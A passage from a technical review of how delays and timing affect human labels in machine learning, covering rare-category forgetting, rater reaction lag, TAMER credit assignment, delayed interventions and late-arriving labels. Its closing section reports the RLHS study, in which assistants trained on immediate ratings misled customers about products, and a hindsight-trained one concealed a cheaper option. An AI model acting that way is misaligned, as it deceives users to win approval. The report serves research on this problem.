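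*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect among students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. The researchers had told them the percentage beforehand, so the students knew that "not cancerous" was usually the right answer. Combining the answers of seven students by majority vote increased the miss rate further, because a majority vote amplifies errors that most people make. Labels for rare categories can therefore contain systematic errors even if no labeller has forgotten anything.

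Forgetting and expectation predict nearly the same errors, because a rare category almost inevitably has long gaps between its items. Both of Pandey and colleagues' schedules contained three targets, so a difference in overall frequency can't explain their result. But labellers may judge frequency from the last dozen posts, so expectation could still explain it. The researchers could have tested this by telling some labellers that another post about an affected individual was coming. If the errors had then disappeared, expectation would be the better explanation.

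The previous item also affects how people label the next one, and not always in the direction expected from slips. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed a task in which crowd workers judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, the odds of choosing one of the two answers were about 43% lower if they had just chosen it than if they had just chosen the other. The estimate adjusts for the experts' answers and each worker's general habits. If choosing an answer had made it more available, workers should have chosen it more often the next time. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers expected the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect black after a run of red.

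In another of their datasets, workers rated 100 translations in a row, and their ratings leaned slightly towards the previous one. For the better workers, this bias shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of the session. They seem to have got used to the scale rather than tired.

### A formula for the error rate

To simulate labellers, Pandey and colleagues turn the class gap into a probability of error:

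error = γ / (1 + exp(−αt + λ))

This is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Here t is the class gap, γ is the highest error rate the curve can reach, α sets how steeply it rises and λ shifts it along the axis. The researchers use α = 0.0434, λ = 0.9025 and γ = 0.75 for the labeller they call slow to forget, and α = 0.03, λ = 1 and γ = 1 for the fast one.

| Class gap | Error, slow forgetting | Error, fast forgetting |
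|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 27% |
| 10 | 29% | 33% |
| 20 | 37% | 40% |
| 50 | 59% | 62% |
| 100 | 73% | 88% |

The simulated labellers give a wrong label more than a fifth of the time even at a gap of zero, when they have had no time to forget, so reordering the posts cannot remove these errors. Despite their names, the two labellers also have similar error rates, which differ by only about five percentage points at gaps up to 50. Over that range, the error rate of the "slow" labeller rises slightly more.

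Pandey and colleagues estimated the slow values from the errors in the crowd study, where the longest gap between targets was 15 posts. At that gap, the formula gives an error rate of 33%, well below the 48% they observed. The figures for gaps of 50 or 100 posts are extrapolations that cannot be checked against the crowd data.

### Dropping the most frequent category

Pandey and colleagues choose posts with error-avoidance sampling, which keeps gaps short by temporarily leaving out a category that appears too often. The method starts with 20 correctly labelled posts from each category and then processes the stream in batches of 18 to 59 posts, depending on the hurricane.

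1. The current model predicts a category for every post in the batch and keeps the posts it is unsure about, with a confidence between 30% and 70%.
2. The algorithm removes any of these posts that the model assigns to the category it is currently leaving out.
3. The labeller labels the rest, and the model retrains after each answer.
4. The algorithm gives every category a score and leaves out the one with the highest score in the next batch.

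The score has two factors. The first is the sum of the model's errors on other categories after it has learned from posts in the category being scored. The second is exp(−ΔT), where ΔT is the time between the category's two most recent appearances, so it is larger when those appearances are closer together. The algorithm starts leaving out categories only after the first three batches.

For example, suppose one in 25 posts sent to the labeller is about affected individuals, and 60% are about infrastructure damage. Leaving out the infrastructure posts cuts the average gap between posts about affected individuals from about 25 posts to 10. According to the formula for slow forgetting, the labeller's error rate on posts about affected individuals then falls from 41% to 29%.

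If ΔT counts posts, the second factor is about 8,000 times larger for a category that appears in consecutive posts than for one that appears every ten posts. The first factor can hardly make up such a difference, so the algorithm would nearly always leave out a category that has just appeared twice in quick succession. The algorithm also depends on the model's predictions, so if the model mistakes a rare post about an injured family for one about infrastructure damage, the labeller may never see it.

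In simulations with tweets from three hurricanes, the method produced better models than either random selection or selection by uncertainty alone, with both the slow and the fast labeller. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random post from a category above a random post from outside it. When the simulated labeller made no errors, the three methods performed about equally well, which suggests that the advantage comes from better labels and not just from a better mix of posts. But like EMMA's simulated users, these labellers forget according to a rule much like the one the method assumes.

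It also matters whether people forget a category because they have read other posts since or because time has passed. Leaving out infrastructure posts reduces how many others the labeller reads between two posts about injured families, but it doesn't make the second one arrive any sooner. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore absolute time. If elapsed time matters more than the number of posts, labellers using the method would still forget the category while waiting for the next example.

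### ORIS

In *ORIS*, Pandey and Purohit, now working with Ziwei Zhu, replace the hand-written rule with one that a program learns by trial and error. As each post arrives, the program either sends it to the labeller or discards it. The labeller marks each of the posts they receive as sadness, joy, surprise, anger or fear.

For each decision, the program receives a numerical summary of the words in the post and, for each emotion, a measure of how recently the labeller used that label. The measure averages over the last three uses because any one of those labels might be wrong. A neural network then estimates the expected long-run reward from picking or discarding the post.

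The reward for picking a post depends on how varied the last ten labels are:

reward = 5 × exp(δ(I − 1))

I is the entropy of those ten labels, and δ is 8 in the better-performing version. The printed formula gives I in bits, with a maximum of 2.32 for five categories, but the reward stays within the stated limit of 5 only if I is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the reward is 5 for two labels of each emotion and about 0.05 for five labels each of two emotions. Discarding a post always gives a reward of 0.01, which is more than the program would get for picking a post that made all ten labels identical.

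The researchers tested the trained program with simulated labellers who forget and a budget of 500 labels. The table gives results for BERT Mini (a small language model) and a labeller with a sigmoid error curve. Label F1 measures the quality of the labeller's answers, and model F1 measures the quality of the model trained on them. Both scores give every emotion equal weight.

| Selection method | Twitter, label F1 | Twitter, model F1 | Reddit, label F1 | Reddit, model F1 |
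|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.9 | 40.4 | 81.2 | 59.6 |
| Uncertainty | 62.7 | 38.9 | 71.6 | 50.2 |
| Diversity | 81.2 | 51.0 | 68.5 | 51.1 |
| ORIS | 86.1 | 56.2 | 98.6 | 76.0 |

ORIS did better than diversity sampling, even though diversity sampling could see the whole dataset in advance. The Reddit result is more impressive because ORIS had learned its selection rule entirely from Twitter posts.

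Much of this success depends on how the simulated labeller forgets. Its error curve has the same form as the earlier one, with γ fixed at 1, but α is now 0.3 and λ is 9. The error rate stays low until the gap reaches about 20 items, then rises steeply. It is 0.2% at a gap of 10, about 5% at 20, 18% at 25, 50% at 30 and 95% at 40. This is the reverse of the forgetting curve from psychology, on which memory falls fastest at the start. It is also hard to reconcile with Pandey and colleagues' earlier labellers, who were wrong about 30% of the time at a gap of 10.

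With a labeller like this, any method that keeps every gap below about 20 works well. This is easy on Reddit, where even the rarest emotion, fear, makes up 11% of the posts. Fear posts arrive often enough to keep the gaps short, and the labels are nearly perfect. On Twitter, the rarest emotion, surprise, makes up only 4% of the posts, and the labels are less accurate. With the earlier "slow" labeller, even a perfect rotation through the five emotions would leave about 24% of the labels wrong.

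Random selection scores surprisingly low on Reddit. With random picks, a gap of 30 or more before a fear post should occur only about 3% of the time, so the formula alone would produce few errors. The score is probably low because the simulation updates the labeller's memory with the label given, not the true emotion. Once the labeller has called a fearful post "sad", the gap for fear keeps growing, and soon the labeller mislabels nearly every fearful post. A real labeller might recover at the next obvious example. If so, the simulation exaggerates the benefit of avoiding the first error.

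*ORIS* also tests a second labeller, whose error rate grows exponentially with the gap. The paper gives this rate as max(1, exp(0.6t − 19)), which is never below 1 and would make every label wrong. The function must be min, which caps the rate at 1. With that correction, the labeller is wrong less than 2% of the time at a gap of 25 and always wrong from 32 onwards, a steeper rise than the sigmoid's.

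The experiments don't test a labeller who never forgets. Even with such a labeller, a balanced set of 500 labels would probably help the model, because model F1 counts rare emotions as much as common ones. Some of the rise from 40.4 to 56.2 on Twitter may therefore be unrelated to memory.

Another obstacle is the amount of labelled data needed to train the selection program. It was trained on 362,210 posts already labelled for the same five emotions, more than 700 times the labelling budget it was designed for. Anyone with that many labelled posts could train an emotion classifier on them directly. The method makes more sense if one trained program can work for many later tasks, but the Reddit test only covers a change of website. A fair comparison in that test would have included a classifier trained on all the Twitter posts.

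### Reminders for real labellers

There are no published results for either algorithm with people whose labels it helped to choose, but other researchers have tested a simpler form of reminder. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in only 10% of the trials. In one version, they scattered 50 extra trials among the 250 real ones. Each extra trial contained a T, and after the student answered, the screen showed where it was. The students found more of the Ts in the real trials, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

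Becker and colleagues concluded that the reminders made the target seem more common, which guided the students' attention towards it. The reminders can't have worked by restoring a forgotten category, because nobody forgets what a T looks like within ten trials. When there were two possible targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. A reminder about injured families might therefore do little to help labellers notice another rare category.

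The field experiment by Epping and colleagues comes closer to everyday labelling. It took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images. Among the images that need labels, contestants also see some with known answers, on which they receive feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Contestants missed fewer of these cancerous images when half the feedback images showed cancerous cells than when only 20% did. Changing the feedback images did not require the platform to discard any images or estimate anyone's memory.

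Reminders take up the labeller's time, however. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, reminders made up a sixth of all trials. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker the same items in a different random order, which takes less time. The gaps between examples of a rare category are no shorter, but they come before different items for different workers. If several people label each item, they are then less likely to all lapse on the same item after a long gap.

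## The view that late responses are attached to the wrong moment

Someone who rates a speaker's mood by moving a slider while watching a video doesn't have to remember anything, but reaction lag can still make the label wrong. If the speaker laughs at 20 seconds and the slider rises at 23, the high rating is attached to whatever came after the laugh. Researchers who study this lag try to move a late response back to the moment that caused it, rather than trust it less.

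### How long people take to respond

Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, measured the lag in SEMAINE, a set of recorded conversations with an operator who plays a happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic character. Raters watched the recordings and tracked the other person's emotions with a mouse cursor. The researchers picked five moments with a clear change in expression and noted when each of six raters responded. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for activation, also called arousal (how calm or excited the person seems), and 3.45 seconds for valence (how negative or positive the person seems). Half of the speaking turns in SEMAINE last less than 2.76 seconds, so a rating often arrives after the turn it describes has ended.

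The lag varied widely around these averages. One rater took 2.7 seconds to register the valence of one event and 9.9 seconds for another. For activation, the lag varied somewhat more between events for the same rater (a standard deviation of 1.73 seconds) than between raters for the same event (1.30 seconds). Five events are a small sample, but they suggest that even a separate correction for each rater would leave much of the variation.

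### Shifting the whole trace

To estimate the lag without measuring it by hand, Mariooryad and Busso compared the ratings with the speaker's face. Software measured 20 facial movements and three head angles in every frame. A program then shifted the ratings back in steps of 40 milliseconds, up to 15 seconds, and calculated the mutual information between face and ratings at each step. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If both follow normal distributions, it is

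I = ½ log(det Σ_F × det Σ_A / det Σ)

Here Σ_F is the covariance matrix of the facial measurements, Σ_A is that of the ratings, Σ is that of both together, and det is the determinant. With one facial measurement and one rating, the formula reduces to −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. For example, if a shift of four seconds raises the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5, the mutual information rises from 0.07 to 0.21 bits. The program chooses the shift at which the mutual information first peaks.

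When the program used one shift for all raters, its estimates averaged 4.57 seconds for activation and 4.25 seconds for valence. Separate estimates for each rater ranged from 1.4 to 11.0 seconds. The slowest rater in the hand measurements also had the longest estimates, but the program estimated this rater's valence lag at 10.9 seconds, about twice the 5.3 seconds measured by hand.

Mariooryad and Busso then trained classifiers to sort 1,049 stretches of speech into two, three or four emotional categories, using either the face or the voice. The table shows their average accuracies over nine such tasks.

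| Correction | Accuracy from face | Accuracy from voice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 45.0% |
| Three seconds for everyone | 51.5% | 47.5% |
| Estimated shift, same for everyone | 52.3% | 47.1% |
| Estimated shift for each rater | 51.9% | 48.2% |

Correcting for the lag clearly helped, but the estimated shifts did little better than a fixed three-second shift, because the mutual information hardly changes between three seconds and the estimated peak.

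The researchers shifted the test labels as well as the training labels, so these accuracies measure how well the face or voice predicts the shifted ratings. There is no independent record of the speakers' emotions to test against. The program chose the shifts that made the ratings most closely related to the face, so some improvement in the face column was almost guaranteed. The voice column is better evidence because the program did not use the voice to choose the shifts.

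Researchers still use a flat shift. The publishers of MSP-Conversation, a collection of podcast recordings, moved its ratings back by three seconds. This works for stored recordings, but a live system can't use a rating before it arrives. Dong and Zareei (2026), in *An offset-drift Kalman filter for continuous emotion recognition and annotation*, used this collection to study a system that corrects an emotion-recognition model with occasional human reviews of four-second windows. When a window ends, the raters have responded only to its first second, so the system must estimate the model's error from that second. Even so, when people reviewed a fifth of the windows, agreement with the raters on arousal rose from 0.47 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The system still improved the predictions when the researchers assumed a lag of 3.5 seconds, which left only half a second of usable ratings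 per window.

### Lags that vary

Differences in lag between raters cause a further problem when researchers average their ratings, as they usually do. If one rater responds to a brief laugh after two seconds and another after ten, the average contains two small bumps eight seconds apart, and shifting the whole average cannot bring them together. Researchers have to correct each rater's trace before averaging.

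*Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), on labelling laughter, describes a direct way to correct for each labeller's delay. The researchers inserted six clips in which they had marked the exact beginning and end of the laughter, then corrected each labeller's responses by that person's average delay on these clips. Unlike Mariooryad and Busso's method, this doesn't depend on the features that the model will later learn from. Because the clips came at six points in the session, they might also show whether a labeller slows down, but averaging the delays hides any such change.

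Mariooryad and Busso suspect that fatigue affects the lag, though they did not test this. If a rater's lag grew from two to four seconds during a session, a three-second correction would be a second too long at the start and a second too short at the end. They also expect the lag to depend on how ambiguous an expression is, in which case a slow response may be a sign that the rater is unsure.

Khorram and colleagues built an emotion-recognition network that learns several delays and combines them. It needed at least eight components with different delays for arousal and 16 for valence. Delays above 7.5 seconds did not improve its predictions. Additional components also make a network more flexible, so these numbers don't directly measure how much people's lags vary. But the network needed shorter delays for laughter than for other speech, which is harder to explain if the lag is constant.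 If a rater responded to a laugh after one second, a flat three-second shift would attach the rating to a moment two seconds before the laugh.

A more recent method learns a distribution of timing errors instead of an average. *Low-Latency State Space Voice Activity Detection with Robust Onset Time Evaluation* (2026) applies it to people who mark when speech begins in a recording. The method uses expectation-maximisation. It estimates how likely each possible timing error is for each recording, using a trained speech detector as a reference, then updates the overall distribution to match, and repeats these two steps. It can't separate the labellers' errors from any consistent error in the detector, so the researchers have to assume the detector's own error is small. They also assume that a labeller's timing error doesn't depend on the sound, which Khorram and colleagues' result for laughter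 gives some reason to doubt.

### Spreading credit over recent actions

A late button press is harder to realign than a late slider trace because it has no shape to match against the signal. Knox and Stone (2009) faced this problem in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* with TAMER, a method in which a person watches a software agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. In Tetris, their agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could easily judge single actions. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time a trainer pressed a key.

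TAMER treats the trainer's delay as random and divides the credit for each press among recent actions. If f is the probability density of the delay, an action's credit is

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t_press − t_end to x = t_press − t_start

Each action's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, and the credits for all actions add up to 1. Knox and Stone calculate this probability by integrating the probability density of response delays. The lower limit is the time from the end of the action to the press, and the upper limit is the time from its start to the press. They give no credit for delays below 0.2 seconds, since people can't react that fast. For Mountain Car, they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely, which spreads each press over three or four actions.

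*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to agents that learn from images and assumed a delay uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 4.0 seconds. Suppose a person watching a household robot presses "good" at 10.0 seconds. Under this assumption, the person is responding to something the robot did between 6.0 and 9.8 seconds, a span of 3.8 seconds. Each action's share of the credit is the number of seconds it takes up within this span, divided by 3.8.

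| Action | Time (seconds) | Overlap with the span | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the table | 4.0–6.6 | 0.6 | 16% |
| Turns | 6.6–7.6 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Picks up a cup | 7.6–9.0 | 1.4 | 37% |
| Backs away | 9.0–10.0 | 0.8 | 21% |

Picking up the cup gets the most credit only because it takes the longest. If the robot chose a new action 20 times a second, as the agent in *Deep TAMER* did, 76 actions would each get about 1.3% of the credit.

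The agent uses these shares to train a model that predicts the person's feedback. In *Deep TAMER*, the error for each action is

credit × (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²

One press therefore also teaches the robot that turning and backing away are good. Only repetition can correct this. If the person praises the robot whenever it picks up a cup, that action will precede every press, while turning and backing away will sometimes be followed by no praise or by "bad". But if the robot always backs away after picking up a cup, the presses can't show which of the two the person liked.

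### Choosing the delay distribution

Knox and Stone had also suggested a gamma distribution with an average delay of about 0.56 seconds. Warnell and colleagues compared it with the uniform distribution in the Atari game Bowling and found that the uniform distribution produced better agents. Trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The uniform distribution gives actions that far back 53% of the credit, while the gamma distribution gives them about 1%. In the robot example, the gamma distribution would assign more than three-quarters of the credit to backing away.

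The comparison involved nine trainers with one distribution and eight with the other, which is too few to estimate the size of the difference well. But it shows that reaction time is only part of the lag, because people also wait for an outcome, and how long they wait depends on the task.

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) reports a test of shorter windows in a navigation task. Agents succeeded 69% of the time with a window of 300 milliseconds, 71% with 600 and 76% with 1,000. The results varied so much between training runs that these differences may well be due to chance.

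Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, returned to a fixed shift. Their trainers rated the agent continuously by moving a mouse over a scale, and the researchers moved these ratings back by two seconds in Bowling and one second in two maze games. The researchers chose the shifts by trying the tasks themselves, although they acknowledge that the delay varies between people and tasks. With 50 trainers, GUIDE's agents did much better in the maze games than agents trained with a version of Deep TAMER. But GUIDE's agents also learned from the games' own rewards, so the shift may have contributed little to the difference.

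In a hide-and-seek maze game, trainers with faster reflexes tended to produce better agents. Zhang and colleagues think that faster trainers' feedback matched the agent's actions more closely. But with a fixed shift of one second, the best match should come from trainers who lag by about one second, not from the fastest. People with quick reflexes may simply be better at following a fast game.

All of these methods fail if the response comes before the event. Suppose the person sees the robot reaching for the cup and presses "good" at 7.5 seconds, just before it picks the cup up. The uniform distribution then gives 68% of the credit to driving to the table and none to picking up the cup. Shifting a slider trace fails in the same way when a rater sees a joke coming, because it moves an already early rating even further from the punchline.

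### When people wait before stepping in

People who supervise a robot or a self-driving car can take control when something goes wrong, and the machine then learns from their actions. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out that a late takeover can teach the wrong lesson. If the supervisor steps in just before a robot hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. In the paper's driving experiments, supervisors sometimes saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as supervisors come to trust the system.

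One experiment measured the harm by training a simulated humanoid with the same amount of data for each delay and a program in place of the human supervisor. The humanoid's average reward was 4,165 when the program stepped in early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

To account for late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues tried treating every action in the 30 steps before a takeover as bad. This worked poorly, probably because many of those actions were fine. They instead asked human supervisors to rate how late each takeover was on a four-point scale, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that could no longer be avoided. If the supervisor was at least as tolerant during a stretch of driving that led to a takeover as during one that didn't, the algorithm assumes that the first stretch contains more error. It learns how bad each action is from many such comparisons, without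 anyone having to say exactly when the trouble began.

In simulated highway driving, 34% of runs with this method ended in a crash or another serious driving error, compared with 85% when the car only copied the supervisors' actions. Part of the improvement came from extra recordings of unsupervised driving; without them, the figure was 50%. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%). The ratings also had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers replaced them with the delay they had asked the supervisors to aim for, the highway figure rose to 58%.

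In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) try to infer when people first became dissatisfied with a robot's movements, without asking them. They used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to the movements. One of their models assumes that a person likes the robot's behaviour more and more until some hidden moment, then less and less until they step in. The algorithm alternates between estimating that moment and learning how people value the robot's behaviour. The movements before an intervention proved useful for predicting when people would correct the robot, while the corrections were better for inferring what people wanted it to do. The data don't include when each person first became dissatisfied, so the researchers could not check the inferred moments directly.

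## The view that a later answer can be as good or better

Labellers can gain information by waiting, as well as lose it. A supervisor who waits to see whether a car recovers from a mistake takes over late, but knows by then whether the mistake mattered. Some answers are no worse for coming late. Doctors who diagnose a complication three weeks after an operation are probably more reliable than they would have been on the first day. With labels like these, the only drawback of delay is that the algorithm has to act without them until they arrive.

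### What it costs to wait for a correct label

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, calculated this cost for algorithms that make a long series of choices and learn the result of each one later. For example, a website chooses an advertisement for each visitor and finds out some time afterwards whether the visitor clicked on it. The usual measure of loss is regret, the total reward of the best fixed choice minus the total reward of the algorithm:

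regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is the reward that choice a would earn at step t, and aₜ is the algorithm's actual choice.

In a stochastic problem, the results for each advertisement come from a fixed probability distribution, like throws of the same die. A click from Monday is then as informative as a click from Tuesday, so the order in which results arrive doesn't matter. Joulani and colleagues keep a queue of results for each advertisement. An ordinary algorithm, built for immediate feedback, picks an advertisement and takes the next result from its queue. If the queue is empty, the website keeps showing that advertisement until a result comes in. The only extra loss comes from the advertisements it shows while waiting:

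regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ

Δᵢ is how much less choice i yields per step than the best choice, and Gᵢ is the expected value of the largest number of its results that are outstanding at once. Suppose 5% of visitors click on one advertisement and 3% on another, and every result arrives within 100 steps. The delay then loses the site at most 0.02 × 100 = 2 clicks, whether it has ten thousand visitors or ten million.

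In an adversarial problem, the results can follow any pattern, including the worst possible one for the algorithm. Monday's clicks may not predict Tuesday's, so the queues no longer work. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the ordinary algorithm. After making a choice, a copy waits for the result before choosing again, and if all the copies are waiting, the program creates another. With a constant delay of 99 steps, there are 100 copies, and each learns from only a hundredth of the steps.

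If the ordinary algorithm's regret after n steps is at most √n, the 100 copies together have a regret of at most 100 × √(n/100) = 10√n. The delay therefore raises the limit tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 after 10,000 steps and from 1,000 to 10,000 after a million. The algorithm still learns, because the limit on its average regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01 between those two points, but the total regret that the delay can add keeps growing.

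These results are upper limits. Joulani and colleagues note that matching lower limits exist only for problems in which the algorithm also learns what its other choices would have earned. The proofs assume that the length of a delay doesn't depend on the result. If a clinic confirms recoveries after one week but complications after four, the first labels to arrive will all be correct but will include too many recoveries. A model trained on them will underestimate the risk of complications.

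### Labels that are out of date on arrival

Most real data drift, which puts them somewhere between data drawn from a fixed distribution and data chosen by a hostile opponent. The changing image collection on which Csaba and colleagues measured a large loss from delay is one example. Researchers who study such streams often call arrival delay "verification latency". Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, point out that a label may already be wrong when it arrives. An engineer might correctly label a machine's vibration as normal, but if someone replaces a part before the label arrives, the same vibration could then indicate a fault.

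Delay also makes active-learning algorithms choose poorly which labels to request. *Stream-Based Active Learning for Sliding Windows Under the Influence of Verification Latency* (Pham, Kottke and colleagues, 2022) studied models that train only on the latest 500 items, so a label that takes 200 steps to arrive is usable for only 300. An ordinary active-learning algorithm doesn't account for this. It won't request a label for an item if it already has labels for similar ones, even if those will have expired by the time the new label arrives. It also doesn't account for requests that are still pending, so it may request nearly the same label many times.

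Pham and colleagues show how these two errors combine. When the labels for one kind of item expire, the algorithm sends a burst of questions about it that lasts until the first answer arrives 200 steps later. By then, the labels for another kind have expired, and the next burst begins.

Their remedy is to judge each question by the data the model will have when the answer arrives. The algorithm leaves out labels that will have expired by then and fills in pending ones with simulated answers, drawn from probabilities estimated from the current labels. The researchers tested this on 12 data streams. A method that estimates how much each label would improve the model ranked first of four without delay, but last, behind random selection, with long delays. With both corrections, it ranked first again in a test with a delay of 200 steps and a budget of 8% of the items. The researchers mostly compare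 average ranks, which don't show how much the methods differed in accuracy.

The remedy requires knowing when each label will arrive. Castellani and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about the delay lowered accuracy by only 0.87% on average, so this requirement may not be a serious weakness. Their own method needs no such assumption and estimates each pending label from the three most similar labelled items, giving more weight to recent ones. It was more accurate than Pham and colleagues' approach, though its accuracy also fell as delays grew.

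Late labels make drift harder to detect. Castellani and colleagues tested detectors that track increases in the model's errors on labelled items. On one dataset, this worked well only if people labelled more than a quarter of the items and the delay was under 200 steps. The researchers therefore switched to a detector that examines the items and needs no labels. After an alarm, the algorithm requests labels at four times the usual rate for about 143 steps, then at half the usual rate for about 857, which keeps the total the same. This improved accuracy considerably. But in most of the tests, the researchers had created the drift by corrupting the items' measurements, which their detector can pick up. It would miss a change in what the labels mean if the items looked the same.

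### Labellers who need to see more examples

Delay can also improve the label. Someone sorting web pages into "basketball" and "other" may hesitate over a page that sells basketball jerseys. After several similar pages, they may decide that clothing doesn't count and label such pages consistently from then on. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, call this moment an epiphany and work out how much waiting for it hinders an algorithm.

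In their model, the labeller knows how to label some items but not those in certain regions, such as basketball clothing. The labeller answers "I don't know" when asked about an item in an unknown region. Each new item from that region has a probability β of causing an epiphany, after which the labeller can label everything in the region. If the algorithm keeps asking about the region, the epiphany takes 1/β questions on average. When β is 0.05, the average is 20 questions for one region, a third of a 60-question budget, and 100 questions for five regions.

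For a single region, Huang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at most

M₁ + M₂ + (3/β) × ln(4/δ)

questions to reach its target accuracy with probability 1 − δ. M₁ is the limit for a labeller who knows everything, and M₂ is the limit for learning from the known items alone. If β and δ are both 0.05, the last term is about 263, much more than the average wait of 20, because the formula must also cover unlucky cases and questions about known items.

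Sometimes the algorithm doesn't need the labeller's epiphany. In one simulation, the label changed at 0.5 on a line from 0 to 1, and the algorithm had to find that point. When the labeller was unsure about items between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions rose almost in proportion to 1/β. When the labeller was unsure about items between 0.7 and 0.9, β made no difference, because answers about other items soon ruled out a label change there.

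An experiment on telling handwritten fives from other digits gave a similar result. If the labeller was initially unsure about threes, which look somewhat like fives, a low β removed the advantage of active learning over random selection. If the labeller was unsure about ones, active learning kept a large advantage whatever the value of β. An algorithm should therefore use questions to teach the labeller only when the labeller is unsure about examples near a decision boundary that the model must learn.

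Huang and colleagues base the model on an experiment by Kulesza and others, in which people sorting documents put off difficult groups and later decided how to label them. But they test it with simulated labellers, and the model leaves out much of what makes real ones unreliable. Its labellers always admit when they don't know, whereas a person who has to choose may guess and make what Pandey and colleagues call a mistake. Its labellers also never forget or reconsider a decision, though Huang and colleagues mention reversible epiphanies as an open problem.

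These labellers improve by seeing more items, so leaving the jersey page in a queue overnight doesn't help unless they look at similar pages in the meantime. Huang and colleagues suggest showing a screenful of related items without asking for labels, which might help labellers reach the decision with less work. The labeller could then return to the first jersey page, and the delay would have done no harm because the page hasn't changed.

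### Judging advice by its consequences

Some judgements are unreliable at first because they depend on something that hasn't happened yet. A customer can say at once whether a shopping assistant was polite, but not whether the television it recommended will be any good. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that training an assistant on immediate ratings rewards it for raising false hopes. Its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, changes ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

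The argument is that the assistant can influence an immediate rating by exaggerating, because that rating reflects the outcome the customer expects. A simulation that doesn't include the conversation predicts what the product will be like regardless of what the assistant said about it. Even if the simulation is somewhat inaccurate, the assistant can't gain by making the product sound better.

Liang and colleagues also prove that judgements approach the ideal as raters see further into the future. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before and rewards range from 0 to 1, stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The result assumes that raters see outcomes correctly and are more likely to choose the better one when the difference is larger.

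The main experiment used an online shop. Each customer saw three products and had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant had a table of prices and features that the customer couldn't see. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and talked to the assistants of two shops. It chose the better service either straight after the conversations or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training, with no human labellers.

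They scored each purchase by its true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

One assistant trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight feedback instead, its rating was 0.41, but its true utility rose to 0.18. In one conversation, the assistant trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television and said it had 8K resolution, although the table didn't specify the resolution. The assistant trained on hindsight feedback correctly recommended the $1,438 model.

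Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

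Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants about equally, so their immediate ratings could not have shown which one was misleading them. Immediate ratings did correlate with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight. An early rating may be informative if the assistant is honest, but a rater can't tell from the conversation alone whether it is.

The human study tested the assistants, not the labels used to train them. To check the labels, the researchers asked 30 people to judge each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model every time. Ten scenarios are too few to rule out occasional disagreement. The outcome was also unusually clear, since a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. By contrast, advice about a career or a medical treatment may take years to prove right or wrong, and luck will affect the result.

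Hindsight can also leave some deception unpunished. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight described the $950 model as the only suitable one. The dishwasher the customer bought had the racks, and the simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues' fuller version of hindsight, which shows the rater everything, would expose the omission, but real customers rarely learn about products they didn't buy.

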